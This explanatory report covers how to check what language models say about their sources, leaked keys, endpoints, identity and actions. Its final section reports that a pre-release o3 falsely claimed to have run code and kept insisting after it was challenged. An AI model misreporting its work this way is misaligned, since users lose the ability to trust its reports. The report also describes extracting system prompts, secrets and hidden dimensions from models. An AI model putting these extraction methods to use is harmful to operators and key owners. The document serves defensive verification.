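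Small changes to a text can hide its source even when the searched collection contains it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested searches for the origin of code after changing the names in it. Each new name broke the text into shorter matching pieces, which also occurred in many other files. For passages longer than 15 tokens, an exact-match tool ranked the true source much lower than a method that compared overall overlap.

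*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for exact matches in the entire training data of the open model OLMo, about 4.6 trillion tokens, and returns results for a typical reply in under five seconds. For a few models, this solves the problem of having only an incomplete collection of training data to search. If a long passage isn't in this data, the model can't have memorised it word for word, but the passage may still be a paraphrase or a flawed recitation of text that is.

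Text that OLMoTrace doesn't highlight may still be in the training data. To avoid clutter, the program keeps only a few of the matches it finds, favouring long ones with rare words. For a reply of 458 tokens, it keeps at most 23.

A highlighted passage may also not appear in full in any training document. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches. Suppose one training document contains "never discuss fines with visitors" and another contains "with visitors under sixteen". If a model writes "never discuss fines with visitors under sixteen", the program could highlight the full phrase even though no document contains that rule. A user can open the documents to check whether any of them contains the whole passage.

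Even a genuine match doesn't prove that a particular document caused the output. The same words may occur on many pages, or the model may have put common words together in the same order. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of what the model wrote or as supporting evidence for it.

Outsiders can't search the full training data of most models. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough data for others to judge how much the training and test data overlapped.

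### Claude's soul document

The clearest known case of a model reciting a private document about itself is Claude Opus 4.5's "soul document". On the day Anthropic released the model, Richard Weiss asked it for its system message, and some replies included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that Claude models often invented sections at the start of their supposed system messages, but this one seemed unusually specific.

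*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss as saying that ten regenerations of the reply differed only in one missing parenthetical remark. The 14,000-token text described the character and values that Claude should have. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, Weiss reconstructed it by combining the output of several copies of the model. The ten repetitions may therefore have covered only part of the text.

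Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that Reddit users also got Claude to produce snippets with identical wording. Willison had seen the document by then but held off writing about it because nobody had confirmed it.

The repetition was much better evidence than it would have been for a short answer. If a model inventing text picked the same token as last time in 99% of cases, the chance of repeating 1,000 tokens exactly would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But this argument fails at a very low temperature, and neither Willison nor Gizmodo gives the temperature used.

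Repetition also couldn't show whether a real text came from the model's weights or its context. The model had presented the text as part of its system message, and its answers would have been equally stable if the document had been in its context. A control with no hidden text in the context could have settled this, because if the model still recited the document, it would have to come from the weights.

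Amanda Askell of Anthropic settled most of these questions on 1 December 2025, when she confirmed that the document was real. She said that Anthropic had used it in supervised learning, which trains a model on example text, and that people at the company called it the "soul doc". The model's name for the section apparently came from that nickname.

| Question | Ten nearly identical replies | Askell's confirmation |
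|---|---|---|
| Did the text have a real source? | Probably | Yes |
| Did the source come from Anthropic? | Unknown | Yes |
| Had Anthropic trained the model on it? | Unknown | Yes |
| Was the wording exact? | Unknown | Mostly, but not always |
| Was the document final? | Unknown | No, Anthropic was still revising it |

The ten replies couldn't establish the exact wording because a model can memorise a mistake and repeat it every time. Askell didn't say where the mistakes were either.

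The model's description of the text was wrong. Willison writes that the document was not part of the system prompt and seemed to have entered the model during training. The model may have mislabelled it because text about how Claude should behave is a likely answer to a request for its instructions, whether that text comes from the context or the weights.

This mistake could have misled anyone who tried to check the text. They would have found no match in Claude's published system prompt or in public text collections, because Anthropic hadn't published the document. That would have suggested the text was invented, although it was mostly accurate.

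On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published the full document, which is much longer than Weiss's copy, as Claude's constitution. Weiss had made the copy before then, so a long passage that appears in both is very strong evidence that the model recited Anthropic's text.

A copy of the constitution recited by a model today would be weaker evidence of what Anthropic used in training, because Anthropic has since released the text under a licence that lets anyone reproduce it. Even another company's model could now recite it.

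## Credentials and endpoints

A credential is a secret string, such as a password or an API key, that a program sends to identify its account and get access to a service. An endpoint is the address where the program reaches the service. A model that can recite a 14,000-token document can also recite a 40-character key from its training data, and it can easily invent one that looks just as real.

### Five findings about a key

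People who find a key in a chatbot's reply often call it "valid" or "real". Those words can refer to five different findings:

| Finding | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The string has the right format | It looks like that issuer's keys | Whether anybody ever issued it |
| It passes a checksum | Something calculated part of it from the rest | Who made it, and whether it works |
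| It appears in a known file | It exists outside the reply | Whether the file holds a real key or a sample |
| It is live | The service accepts it now | Whose it is, and whether it is a decoy |
| It belongs to this operator | The operator's records list it | How the model got it |

Whether a key works doesn't establish whether it belongs to the operator. Operators replace old keys, and a working key may belong to a stranger whose code was in the training data. A published key is less likely to work. For example, the hosting company Vercel automatically revokes its credentials when they appear in public code on GitHub, according to its article *Introducing new token formats and secret scanning*.

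The user may also have typed the key earlier in the conversation. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a manual inspection of 209 coding conversations with chatbots. Actual secrets appeared in 111 of them, and in 84 of those the user had supplied a secret.

### Prefixes, lengths and checksums

Many issuers give their keys a fixed prefix and length. A Google API key, for example, is "AIza" followed by 35 characters. The invented token that MiniMax M2.5 mixed with a real code had no known issuer, so there was no format to check it against.

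The right format is weak evidence that a credential or endpoint is real, because models learn formats from the code they train on. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) got five code-writing models to produce 101 well-formed GitHub access tokens, but could not confirm that any were real. Their software blocked characters that the format doesn't allow, which made well-formed but invented tokens more likely.

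A checksum is a short code calculated from the rest of a string, usually to catch copying errors. GitHub added one to its tokens in 2021. Its older tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters with no prefix, so they looked like many other kinds of data. A new personal access token has the prefix "ghp_", 30 random characters and a six-character checksum. The code of *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39*, a program that looks for leaked keys, shows how to check one:

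1. Confirm that the string starts with "ghp_" and that exactly 36 letters and digits follow.
2. Separate the first 30 of those characters from the last six.
3. Apply CRC32 to the 30 characters. This standard formula turns any text into a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295.
4. Write the number in base 62, which uses the ten digits and the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters. Add zeros at the front if the result has fewer than six characters.
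5. Compare the result with the last six characters of the token.

The check runs on the user's own computer and doesn't contact GitHub. If the last six characters are random, the chance that they match is

1 ÷ 62⁶ = 1 ÷ 56,800,235,584

or about one in 57 billion. Even among a billion tokens invented at random, there would be less than a 2% chance of finding a single one that passed.

The check can't detect a deliberate fake, because the formula is public. *TokenChecksum* is a free software library that generates tokens of this design with any prefix. An agent that can run code, or an operator who wants convincing decoys, could do the same. Willison (2021), in *5th April 2021*, praised GitHub's design because it lets scanners tell a real token from "a coincidental string", but that ability doesn't extend to deliberate fakes. *TokenChecksum* recommends including a secret in the calculation,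 which would stop outsiders from making tokens that pass but also from checking tokens.

A string that fails the check may still be a real token that the model recited with one wrong character, because CRC32 catches every single-character change. The scanner reports a "ghp_" string of the wrong length as "not applicable" rather than "invalid". npm tokens have the same kind of checksum, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format*, but a checker needs to know each issuer's rules.

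Those rules go out of date. GitHub (2026) announced in April that its installation tokens, which apps use to act on an account, would grow from 40 characters to about 520, and advised developers not to check tokens against fixed patterns. In May, GitHub (2026) recommended a looser pattern for developers who still needed one, then revised that advice before the end of the month. Someone using the old rule would mistake a real new token for a fake. A 40-character token could still be real, because the change doesn't affect GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines.

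### What a signed web token reveals

The new installation tokens contain a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed credentials. A JWT has three parts separated by dots: a header that names the signing method, a set of claims, and a signature. The header and claims are normally encoded but not encrypted, so anyone can decode them.

An example program from GitHub (2024) creates a token with three claims: its issuer, issue time and expiry time. The program sets the issue time 60 seconds in the past, in case two clocks disagree, and the expiry time at most ten minutes ahead. Such a token in yesterday's chat would therefore have expired. An expiry time earlier than the issue time would suggest that the model invented the token.

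Plausible claims in a token are weak evidence, because anyone can write them. Even a correct app ID proves little, since GitHub doesn't treat app IDs as secrets. The signature is much stronger evidence. If the issuer publishes its public key, a program can confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed those exact claims. A model can't invent a signature that passes this check, but it can copy one from an expired token. Only GitHub can check the signatures in its new installation tokens.

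### Memorised and invented keys in code models

In an early study of keys in code models, *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), Huang and colleagues removed keys from public code files and had two commercial assistants, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, fill the gaps. Nie and colleagues report that Copilot produced 2,702 credentials and CodeWhisperer 129. Huang and colleagues identified two valid ones, but they tried only a limited number, so we don't know what share of the 2,831 were valid.

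Nie and colleagues used a similar design to study how real and invented keys differ. They had StarCoder2-15B, an open model, fill in the keys missing from 2,400 files. They counted a key as real if the service accepted it, or if it appeared on GitHub and wasn't just a usage example. They compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones.

The model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens of real keys than to those of invented ones. By the tenth token, the probabilities were above 90% for all 100 real Google keys but scattered between 0 and 90% for many invented keys. The first few tokens had low probabilities even in real keys, apparently because the model had not yet narrowed its output to one memorised string.

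High probability shows that a model has memorised a string, but the string may be a sample key rather than a real one. Nie and colleagues trained a classifier on these differences and tested it on five models. On DeepSeek-Coder, only 47% of the tokens the classifier accepted came from real keys, because the model had memorised a sample key ending in "EXAMPLE". The researchers suspect that models have mostly memorised the key in Amazon's documentation, AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, rather than real Amazon keys. Anyone checking a key should therefore search for it in the issuer's documentation.

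The share of well-formed keys that were real varied widely. In the main test, which covered six types of key, the five models produced 2,684 well-formed keys with the researchers' method, and 1,076 of them (about 40%) were real. For eight other types, 81 of 1,139 (7%) were real. Some of the rest may once have worked, because the researchers counted a key as invented if it had expired and disappeared from GitHub.

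In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the keys themselves. They trained three open models on code containing 100 keys for each of five services. Of the well-formed keys their system produced, between about 2% (for OpenAI) and 24% (for Google) were real. So at least three quarters were invented for every service, even though the models had trained on real ones. The system was designed to extract keys, so these rates don't show what ordinary questions would produce.

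The researchers also rejected candidates with repetitive stretches or too little variety. This filter removed no real keys, but it raised the share of candidates that were real only from 6.2% to 6.9%. Looking random therefore makes a string only slightly more likely to be real.

Zhao and colleagues also obtained keys from three deployed models, including GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found public matches on GitHub for all of them. Coincidence can't explain a match on a long random string. Anyone repeating this check should also look at the file's date, because developers publish AI-written code, and a file newer than the model may contain a key the model invented. Claude Haiku's two keys were for DeepSeek's service, so they are evidence of memorised public code, not of a leak from Anthropic's systems.

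### Checking an address

Suppose the chatbot of the imaginary Hill Library names this address as an internal endpoint: https://fines.hill-library.example/v2/accounts. The domain is "hill-library.example", "fines" is a subdomain, and "/v2/accounts" is a path on the server. There are four common ways to check such an address:

- A name lookup asks the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, whether it has a record for the name.
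- A certificate search looks in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers.
- A documentation search looks for the address in the provider's published manuals.
- A web request asks the server for the page and records the reply.

Each check can give a misleading answer:

| Check | What a positive result shows | Why a negative result isn't proof of invention |
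|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The name has a public record | The name may exist only on the operator's own network |
| Certificate search | Somebody who controlled the name once obtained a certificate for it | One certificate can cover every subdomain without listing them |
| Documentation search | The provider has published the address | Companies seldom publish internal addresses |
| Web request | A server answers | The server may ignore strangers |

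None of the positive results shows that an address is internal. A documented address is real but public, so the model could have learned it in training. Some domains also return a record for every subdomain, and some servers send the same page or login request for every path. For name lookups, a random subdomain that nobody would use can serve as a control. If it gives the same result as "fines", the result is no evidence that "fines" is real.

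Numerical addresses can be even harder to check. Internet standards reserve some ranges, such as addresses beginning with 10 or 192.168, for private networks. Thousands of organisations use the same private addresses, so an outsider can't confirm or rule out a claim that a library's database is at 10.4.0.12. The standards also reserve ranges solely for examples in documentation, so an address such as 203.0.113.42 shouldn't lead to a real server.

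A model can learn genuine internal addresses if its operator trains it on internal records. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) planted 20 identifiers, such as host names and numerical addresses, each in ten artificial security records, and trained four small models on the records. They then ranked each identifier against 100 similar alternatives to measure its exposure, which would be about 1 bit by chance and 6.7 at most. With ordinary training, the four models averaged between 3.5 and 5.0 bits. In three of them, realistic internal identifiers had higher exposure than identifiers from ranges reserved for documentation.

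### Invented web addresses

Models often invent addresses for well-known companies. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which the security company asked a model where to log in to 50 brands. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-4.1. Its answers contained 97 domains:

| Domain | Number | Share |
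|---|---|---|
| Belonged to the right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Unregistered, parked or empty | 28 | 29% |
| Belonged to an unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

A name lookup alone would have confirmed the five unrelated businesses as existing addresses, even though they were wrong answers.

In a much larger test, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small commercial models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37% did not work. The prompts were designed to produce invented addresses, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower.

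Of the addresses that failed, 49.7% had an invented path on a real domain, 39.5% had an invented subdomain of a real domain, and 10.8% had an unregistered domain. Checking only whether the domain was real would therefore have missed 89% of the failed addresses. Unit 42 says that attackers could register about 250,000 invented domains, but its own breakdown includes only about 87,600 addresses with an unregistered domain.

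As with package names, someone may later register an invented domain. On 8 March 2026, Unit 42 recorded both models producing addresses on a nonexistent domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. They did so at all three temperatures tested, including 0.1. On 31 March, a criminal registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace to steal card details. In another case, 51 days passed between the recording and the registration.

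Comparing dates doesn't catch every false address. One domain that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates had belonged to a criminal for 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 therefore also checks who owns a domain by comparing its registrar, registered owner and name servers with those of the brand's known domains.

Invented links in code carry similar risks. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) warns that models refer to GitHub accounts that don't exist, which an attacker can create. It also mentions expired domains, where the model may have correctly recalled an address that has since closed or changed hands.

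Opening an address to test it can be dangerous. Threat databases listed 13,229 of the 2.1 million addresses in Unit 42's data, about 0.6%, as malicious. Looking up who owns an address is safer than opening it.

### Why outsiders shouldn't try a key

Trying a key to find out whether it is real may be a crime without the owner's permission, even if the user only logs in and leaves. Laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access itself. The account may also belong to someone other than the chatbot's operator. Anyone who tried Claude Haiku's keys would have been using strangers' accounts. Nie and colleagues sent keys to the services only to check whether they worked, but Zhao and colleagues decided against this on ethical grounds.

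The result would also be hard to interpret. A service may reject a real key because the owner has revoked it or allows it only from certain machines. It may also accept a honeytoken, and the operator would then see what looks like an attack.

It is safer to report the key privately to the operator, with the full reply, the time and the name of the model. Posting the key or pasting it into a website that decodes tokens could expose it if it is real. The report shouldn't present the key as a proven leak. OpenAI's bug bounty programme pays people for reporting security flaws. When it opened in April 2023, its rules excluded replies in which the model only pretends to reveal secrets. A finder should read the current rules before testing anything.

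The operator can check the key without logging in:

1. Calculate a hash of the reported string. A hash is a fixed-length code that is always the same for the same text, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to a long random key.
2. Compare it with the hashes of all current and past keys in the company's secret store, including decoys.
3. If nothing matches, search the store for keys that share a long run of characters with the string. One wrong character changes the whole hash, so a slightly faulty copy of a real key won't match.
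4. If a key matches, revoke it and issue a new one.
5. Search old system prompts, tool results, the conversation and any training data for the string, to find out where the model got it.
6. Search the access logs for uses of the key that the company can't explain.

Finders can also send only the hash instead of emailing the key itself. This isn't safe for anything easy to guess. There are only 16,777,216 IPv4 addresses whose first number is 10, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by adding a secret to the calculation, but both sides then need the secret. Kapelinski and Kreutz used keyed hashes to replace host names and addresses in training records, so that only someone with the secret could connect a code to the original.

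If the key was in the system prompt, the operator should put the new one in the software that runs the tool instead. OWASP also advises against relying on the model to decide what each user may do, so the software should check permissions itself.

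## Claims about model identity, architecture and running environment

A model's name is usually public, and its maker can easily teach it in training. Models still often get it wrong. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs:

| Answer | Share of 250 replies |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 12.8% |
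| Only the right maker or family | 43.6% |
| Another model from the same maker | 10.4% |
| A model from another maker | 25.2% |

About three quarters of the replies were consistent with the right maker, but few gave the right version. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3 gave their exact names, and both did so every time. In all ten of their replies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5, so asking again would have made these errors look more credible.

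The researchers treated the model name in each API request as correct. If a service had secretly run a different model, they would have marked a truthful answer as wrong.

### Where a wrong name comes from

A system prompt can give a model a false name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. The models then gave their real identity much less often, although some contradicted the prompt.

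A model can also pick up a name from another model's outputs. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three AI models tried to identify who wrote a text, and all three attributed almost everything by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. US agencies had reported that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. But a similar style doesn't prove that a model has also learned Claude's name.

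The model a chatbot claims to be can depend on the language of the question. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes Google's Gemini-Pro claiming to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when someone asked it in Chinese.

JustAsk tested 41 models, and 11 named the wrong developer. Six of those never gave the right one, two were sometimes right, and three corrected themselves after Zheng and colleagues confronted them with information about the API endpoint. Such information can give away the answer, so those corrections are poor evidence of self-knowledge. Five of the 11 claimed to come from OpenAI, more than for any other developer. The paper's details need some care because its table of false claims includes a developer, Morph, that isn't on its list of tested models.

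Developers can considerably reduce how often a model misidentifies itself. *STEMMA* tested 16 models with indirect questions about their identity, some inside stories or pictures. Kimi K2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 61% of conversations, but K2.6 did so in 11%. For Qwen, the rate fell from 74% in version 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports even better results for four reasoning models, which gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact names. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was right about its family every time, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong every time in Yan and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions, but the contrast shows why a good result for one version may not apply to the next.

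### Size and knowledge cutoff

Models are much worse at reporting their specifications. When Cai and colleagues asked open models for details such as their parameter count, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. The models often refused or made up a value.

A model may also give an older model's knowledge cutoff as its own. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists reported cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and September 2024 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 output a cutoff of October 2023 for itself, it might be repeating a fact about GPT-4o.

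A user can check a model's claimed training cutoff by turning off web search and asking about events from each month. Correct answers about unpredictable events from mid-2024 would rule out a cutoff of October 2023, unless the context contained the answers. Wrong answers are weaker evidence about the cutoff, because a model may never have learned about an event that happened before it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* uses a similar test, with some questions about 2,226 dated facts and separate questions about whether the model knows them.

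### Identifying a model from its answers

Outsiders can identify a model more reliably by comparing its ordinary answers with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 60 services they built from six models. For each service, they ran each of the six models with their best guess at the service's prompt and chose the model whose replies were most similar to the service's. They identified 43 services correctly (71.7%), compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

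Newer methods need no long replies. Yan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions that have no correct answer. When they asked four models which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four chose the lion 20 times out of 20. When they asked the models simply to choose an African animal, the answers were very different:

| Model | Most common choice | Times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Giraffe | 20 |
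| Claude Sonnet 5 | Elephant | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Zebra | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Lion | 20 |

Answers to ten such questions identified the right model among 25 in 99.0% of tests. The test and reference answers came from the same services, so this result shows that the services differ but doesn't establish that each was running the model it advertised.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Parikh first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, usually from eight replies per question. The probability that a model gives a particular answer is then roughly

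(times it gave that answer + 0.1) ÷ (number of replies + 0.1 × V)

where V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The added 0.1 keeps a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out. Suppose V is 20, and model A answered "petrichor" in six of eight replies while model B never did. The probabilities are 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61 for A and 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 for B, so one "petrichor" has a likelihood ratio of 61 in favour of A.

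Parikh multiplies the probabilities across questions and picks the model with the highest result. The method identified the exact model 28.1% of the time with five questions and 92.5% of the time with forty. In a blind test on a second hosting company, it identified all ten models.

Hidden text, such as a system prompt, can change a model's answers and make the model harder to identify. In Parikh's tests, a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Yan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 inside OpenClaw, an agent that warns its model not to trust outside content. They identified the model 67.1% of the time with ten answers and 96.5% of the time with 30.

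These methods are also less reliable when the real model isn't among the candidates. In that case, Parikh's method still picks the closest match. Yan and colleagues added an option to answer "unknown". In a test with 20 known models and five unknown ones, their method detected unknown models 89.9% of the time and wrongly rejected known ones about 5% of the time.

A dishonest provider could recognise published questions and send only those to the genuine model. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, though the paper doesn't test this defence.

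### Testing whether two services give the same output

If the user has trusted access to the claimed model, a statistical test can compare it with the suspect service without naming an alternative. Model Equality Testing, a method from 2024, collects replies to the same prompts from both and calculates

difference = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

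The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two replies from service A match at 30 positions on average, as do two from service B. If a reply from A and one from B also match at 30 on average, the difference is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If they match at only 22, the difference is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. To test whether a difference of 16 could be due to chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates. If almost no shuffle gives a difference that large, the services probably have different output distributions.

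A difference doesn't prove that the provider has substituted another model. Two honest providers may run the same model with different temperatures, software or hidden prompts. Parikh cites an experiment in which this test wrongly rejected genuine models 67% of the time when they ran with an added system prompt.

The test can also miss real substitutions. A provider can save money by quantising a model, or storing its weights with less precision. Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing rarely detected quantised versions of smaller models. They also trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit versions of four models from the originals, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

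A provider might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for legitimate differences between providers and looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. Model Equality Testing, adjusted for the same differences, never detected a 10% substitution.

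API-TAIL failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model. It also needs a local copy of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

### Version labels and billing records

An API reply usually includes metadata such as the model's name. OpenAI's metadata may also include a dated version and a code called a system fingerprint, which identifies the server configuration. The provider's software writes these fields, so they don't depend on what the model has learned about itself. They are good evidence if the user trusts the provider and connects to it directly, but a dishonest reseller can put any name in the model field.

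The number of tokens on the bill can be more revealing, because different model families split the same text differently. Parikh found an endpoint on OpenRouter that claimed to serve Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but whose one-word answers matched Google's Gemma 4 31B. Maverick came 91st among the 94 candidates. The bills for three test messages gave the same result:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
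|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect endpoint | 20 tokens | 43 tokens | 24 tokens |
| Gemma 4 31B elsewhere | 20 | 43 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere | 15 | 40 | 21 |

Two of the endpoint's three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4, while replies from two other Maverick endpoints always named Llama and Meta. The self-report alone would have been weak evidence, but these controls and the bills made it much stronger. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official model and did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter confirmed the counts and no longer listed the endpoint by 20 October 2026.

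Billing can also reveal hidden context. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Grok's excess was 1,235 tokens for every message, which suggests that somebody had added a fixed text, but the count doesn't show what the text contained. A normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text, because five models gave the correct date with no extra tokens billed for it.

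### How common substitution is

How often an endpoint serves a different model from the one it claims depends on who is selling access. Parikh checked 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. Of the other four, one was the false Maverick, one was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained. At that rate, substitution would account for at most about two of the 41 models in JustAsk's test, which also used OpenRouter, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 11 wrong names.

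*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found far more problems among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to commercial models in countries where the makers don't offer it. The team identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed an identity check based on their replies.

The check's error rate is too low to explain this. On endpoints the researchers had set up, it wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no model substitution and missed 5% of cases with one. Across 24 endpoints with no substitution, it should have produced about one false alarm.

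Evidence that an endpoint isn't running the claimed model is stronger than evidence about which model it is running instead. Two supposed GPT-5 endpoints most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and such a small model would probably have done much worse. The model they were actually running may not have been among the candidates.

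A model can pass an identity check and still perform worse than the official version. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but their accuracy on a medical test was about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have limited the model's reasoning to save money.

Providers could offer stronger proof with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about the software and weights it has loaded. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. Users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and providers would have to agree to use the environment.

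### Recovering a hidden dimension

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers recovered one fact about closed models' architecture without asking the models about it.

Before choosing a token, a model summarises the context as a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the hidden dimension. The model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A model may have 100,000 tokens but a hidden dimension of only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently.

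Consider a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. If the hidden state is (a, b), the four scores are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is the second minus the first. Every further row will also be a combination of the first two, so the table of scores has rank 2 no matter how many prompts the outsider adds. The outsider can therefore learn the hidden dimension from the rank.

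For a real model, the number of prompts must exceed the hidden dimension. Rounding errors also make the rows of scores slightly inconsistent, so the researchers calculate singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply once the number of directions exceeds the hidden dimension.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let users raise any token's score through a setting called logit bias. The researchers used this setting to bring other tokens into the visible list, then subtracted the amount they had added. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. OpenAI also confirmed their result for GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked them not to publish the number. In a separate 2024 paper, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension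 at about 4,096.

The method measures how many dimensions a model's hidden states effectively use, which can be fewer than the model's hidden dimension. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, it gave 757.

A model's hidden dimension can help test a claim about its size but can't settle it. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, has roughly 12 × number of layers × (hidden dimension)² weights, not counting its vocabulary. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, it has about 6.4 billion weights if it has 32 layers and 12.9 billion if it has 64. Other designs can have many more weights with the same hidden dimension and number of layers.

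OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the research. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias. As a result, outsiders usually can't use this method to check a current closed model's claim about its architecture.

### Invented actions

Models also make claims about what they have done. In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

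In another, the user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and said it had tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake and kept saying it had run the program.

Transluce suggests several explanations, including training that rewards correct final answers without checking how the model reached them. Another possible cause is that the software removes the model's private reasoning between turns. If the user then asks how the model got a number, it no longer has that reasoning in its context and may make up a plausible method. The report describes a pre-release model, so it doesn't show how often current models do this.

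### Proof that code ran

A user can test a model's claim that it runs code by asking for a result it could hardly produce without code, such as the SHA-256 hash of a new random string. The user then calculates the hash on their own computer and compares the results. The chance of guessing the hash correctly is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The string must be new because the training data contains the hashes of common words.

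A capable model might still calculate one hash without a tool. For a short string, SHA-256 takes about 600 additions and 1,700 other operations on 32-bit numbers. A model that reasons at length could write them all out, but a single mistake would almost certainly make the hash wrong. If the model gets each operation right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting all 2,300 right is 10%, and at 99.99% it is 79%. A short reply doesn't rule out such a calculation, because the service may hide the model's reasoning.

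The user can make the test much harder by asking for a million rounds, each hashing the previous result. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, but a model without one to run code on would have to write out about 2.3 billion operations. A correct answer is overwhelming evidence that a program did the calculation.

A correct hash doesn't show which computer ran the program, so even if o3 had returned one, its story about the MacBook could still have been false. It also doesn't verify the model's other claims, such as which version of Python it used or whether it ran the tests it described. A wrong hash is weaker evidence than a correct one, because the model may have a working tool and fail to use it, or miscopy one of the 64 characters.

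A user can test claims about visiting a website in a similar way. The user puts a new random string on a page of their own website, at an address nobody else knows, and asks the model what the page says. If the reply contains the string, something must have fetched the page. The website's access log should also show the visit and its time.

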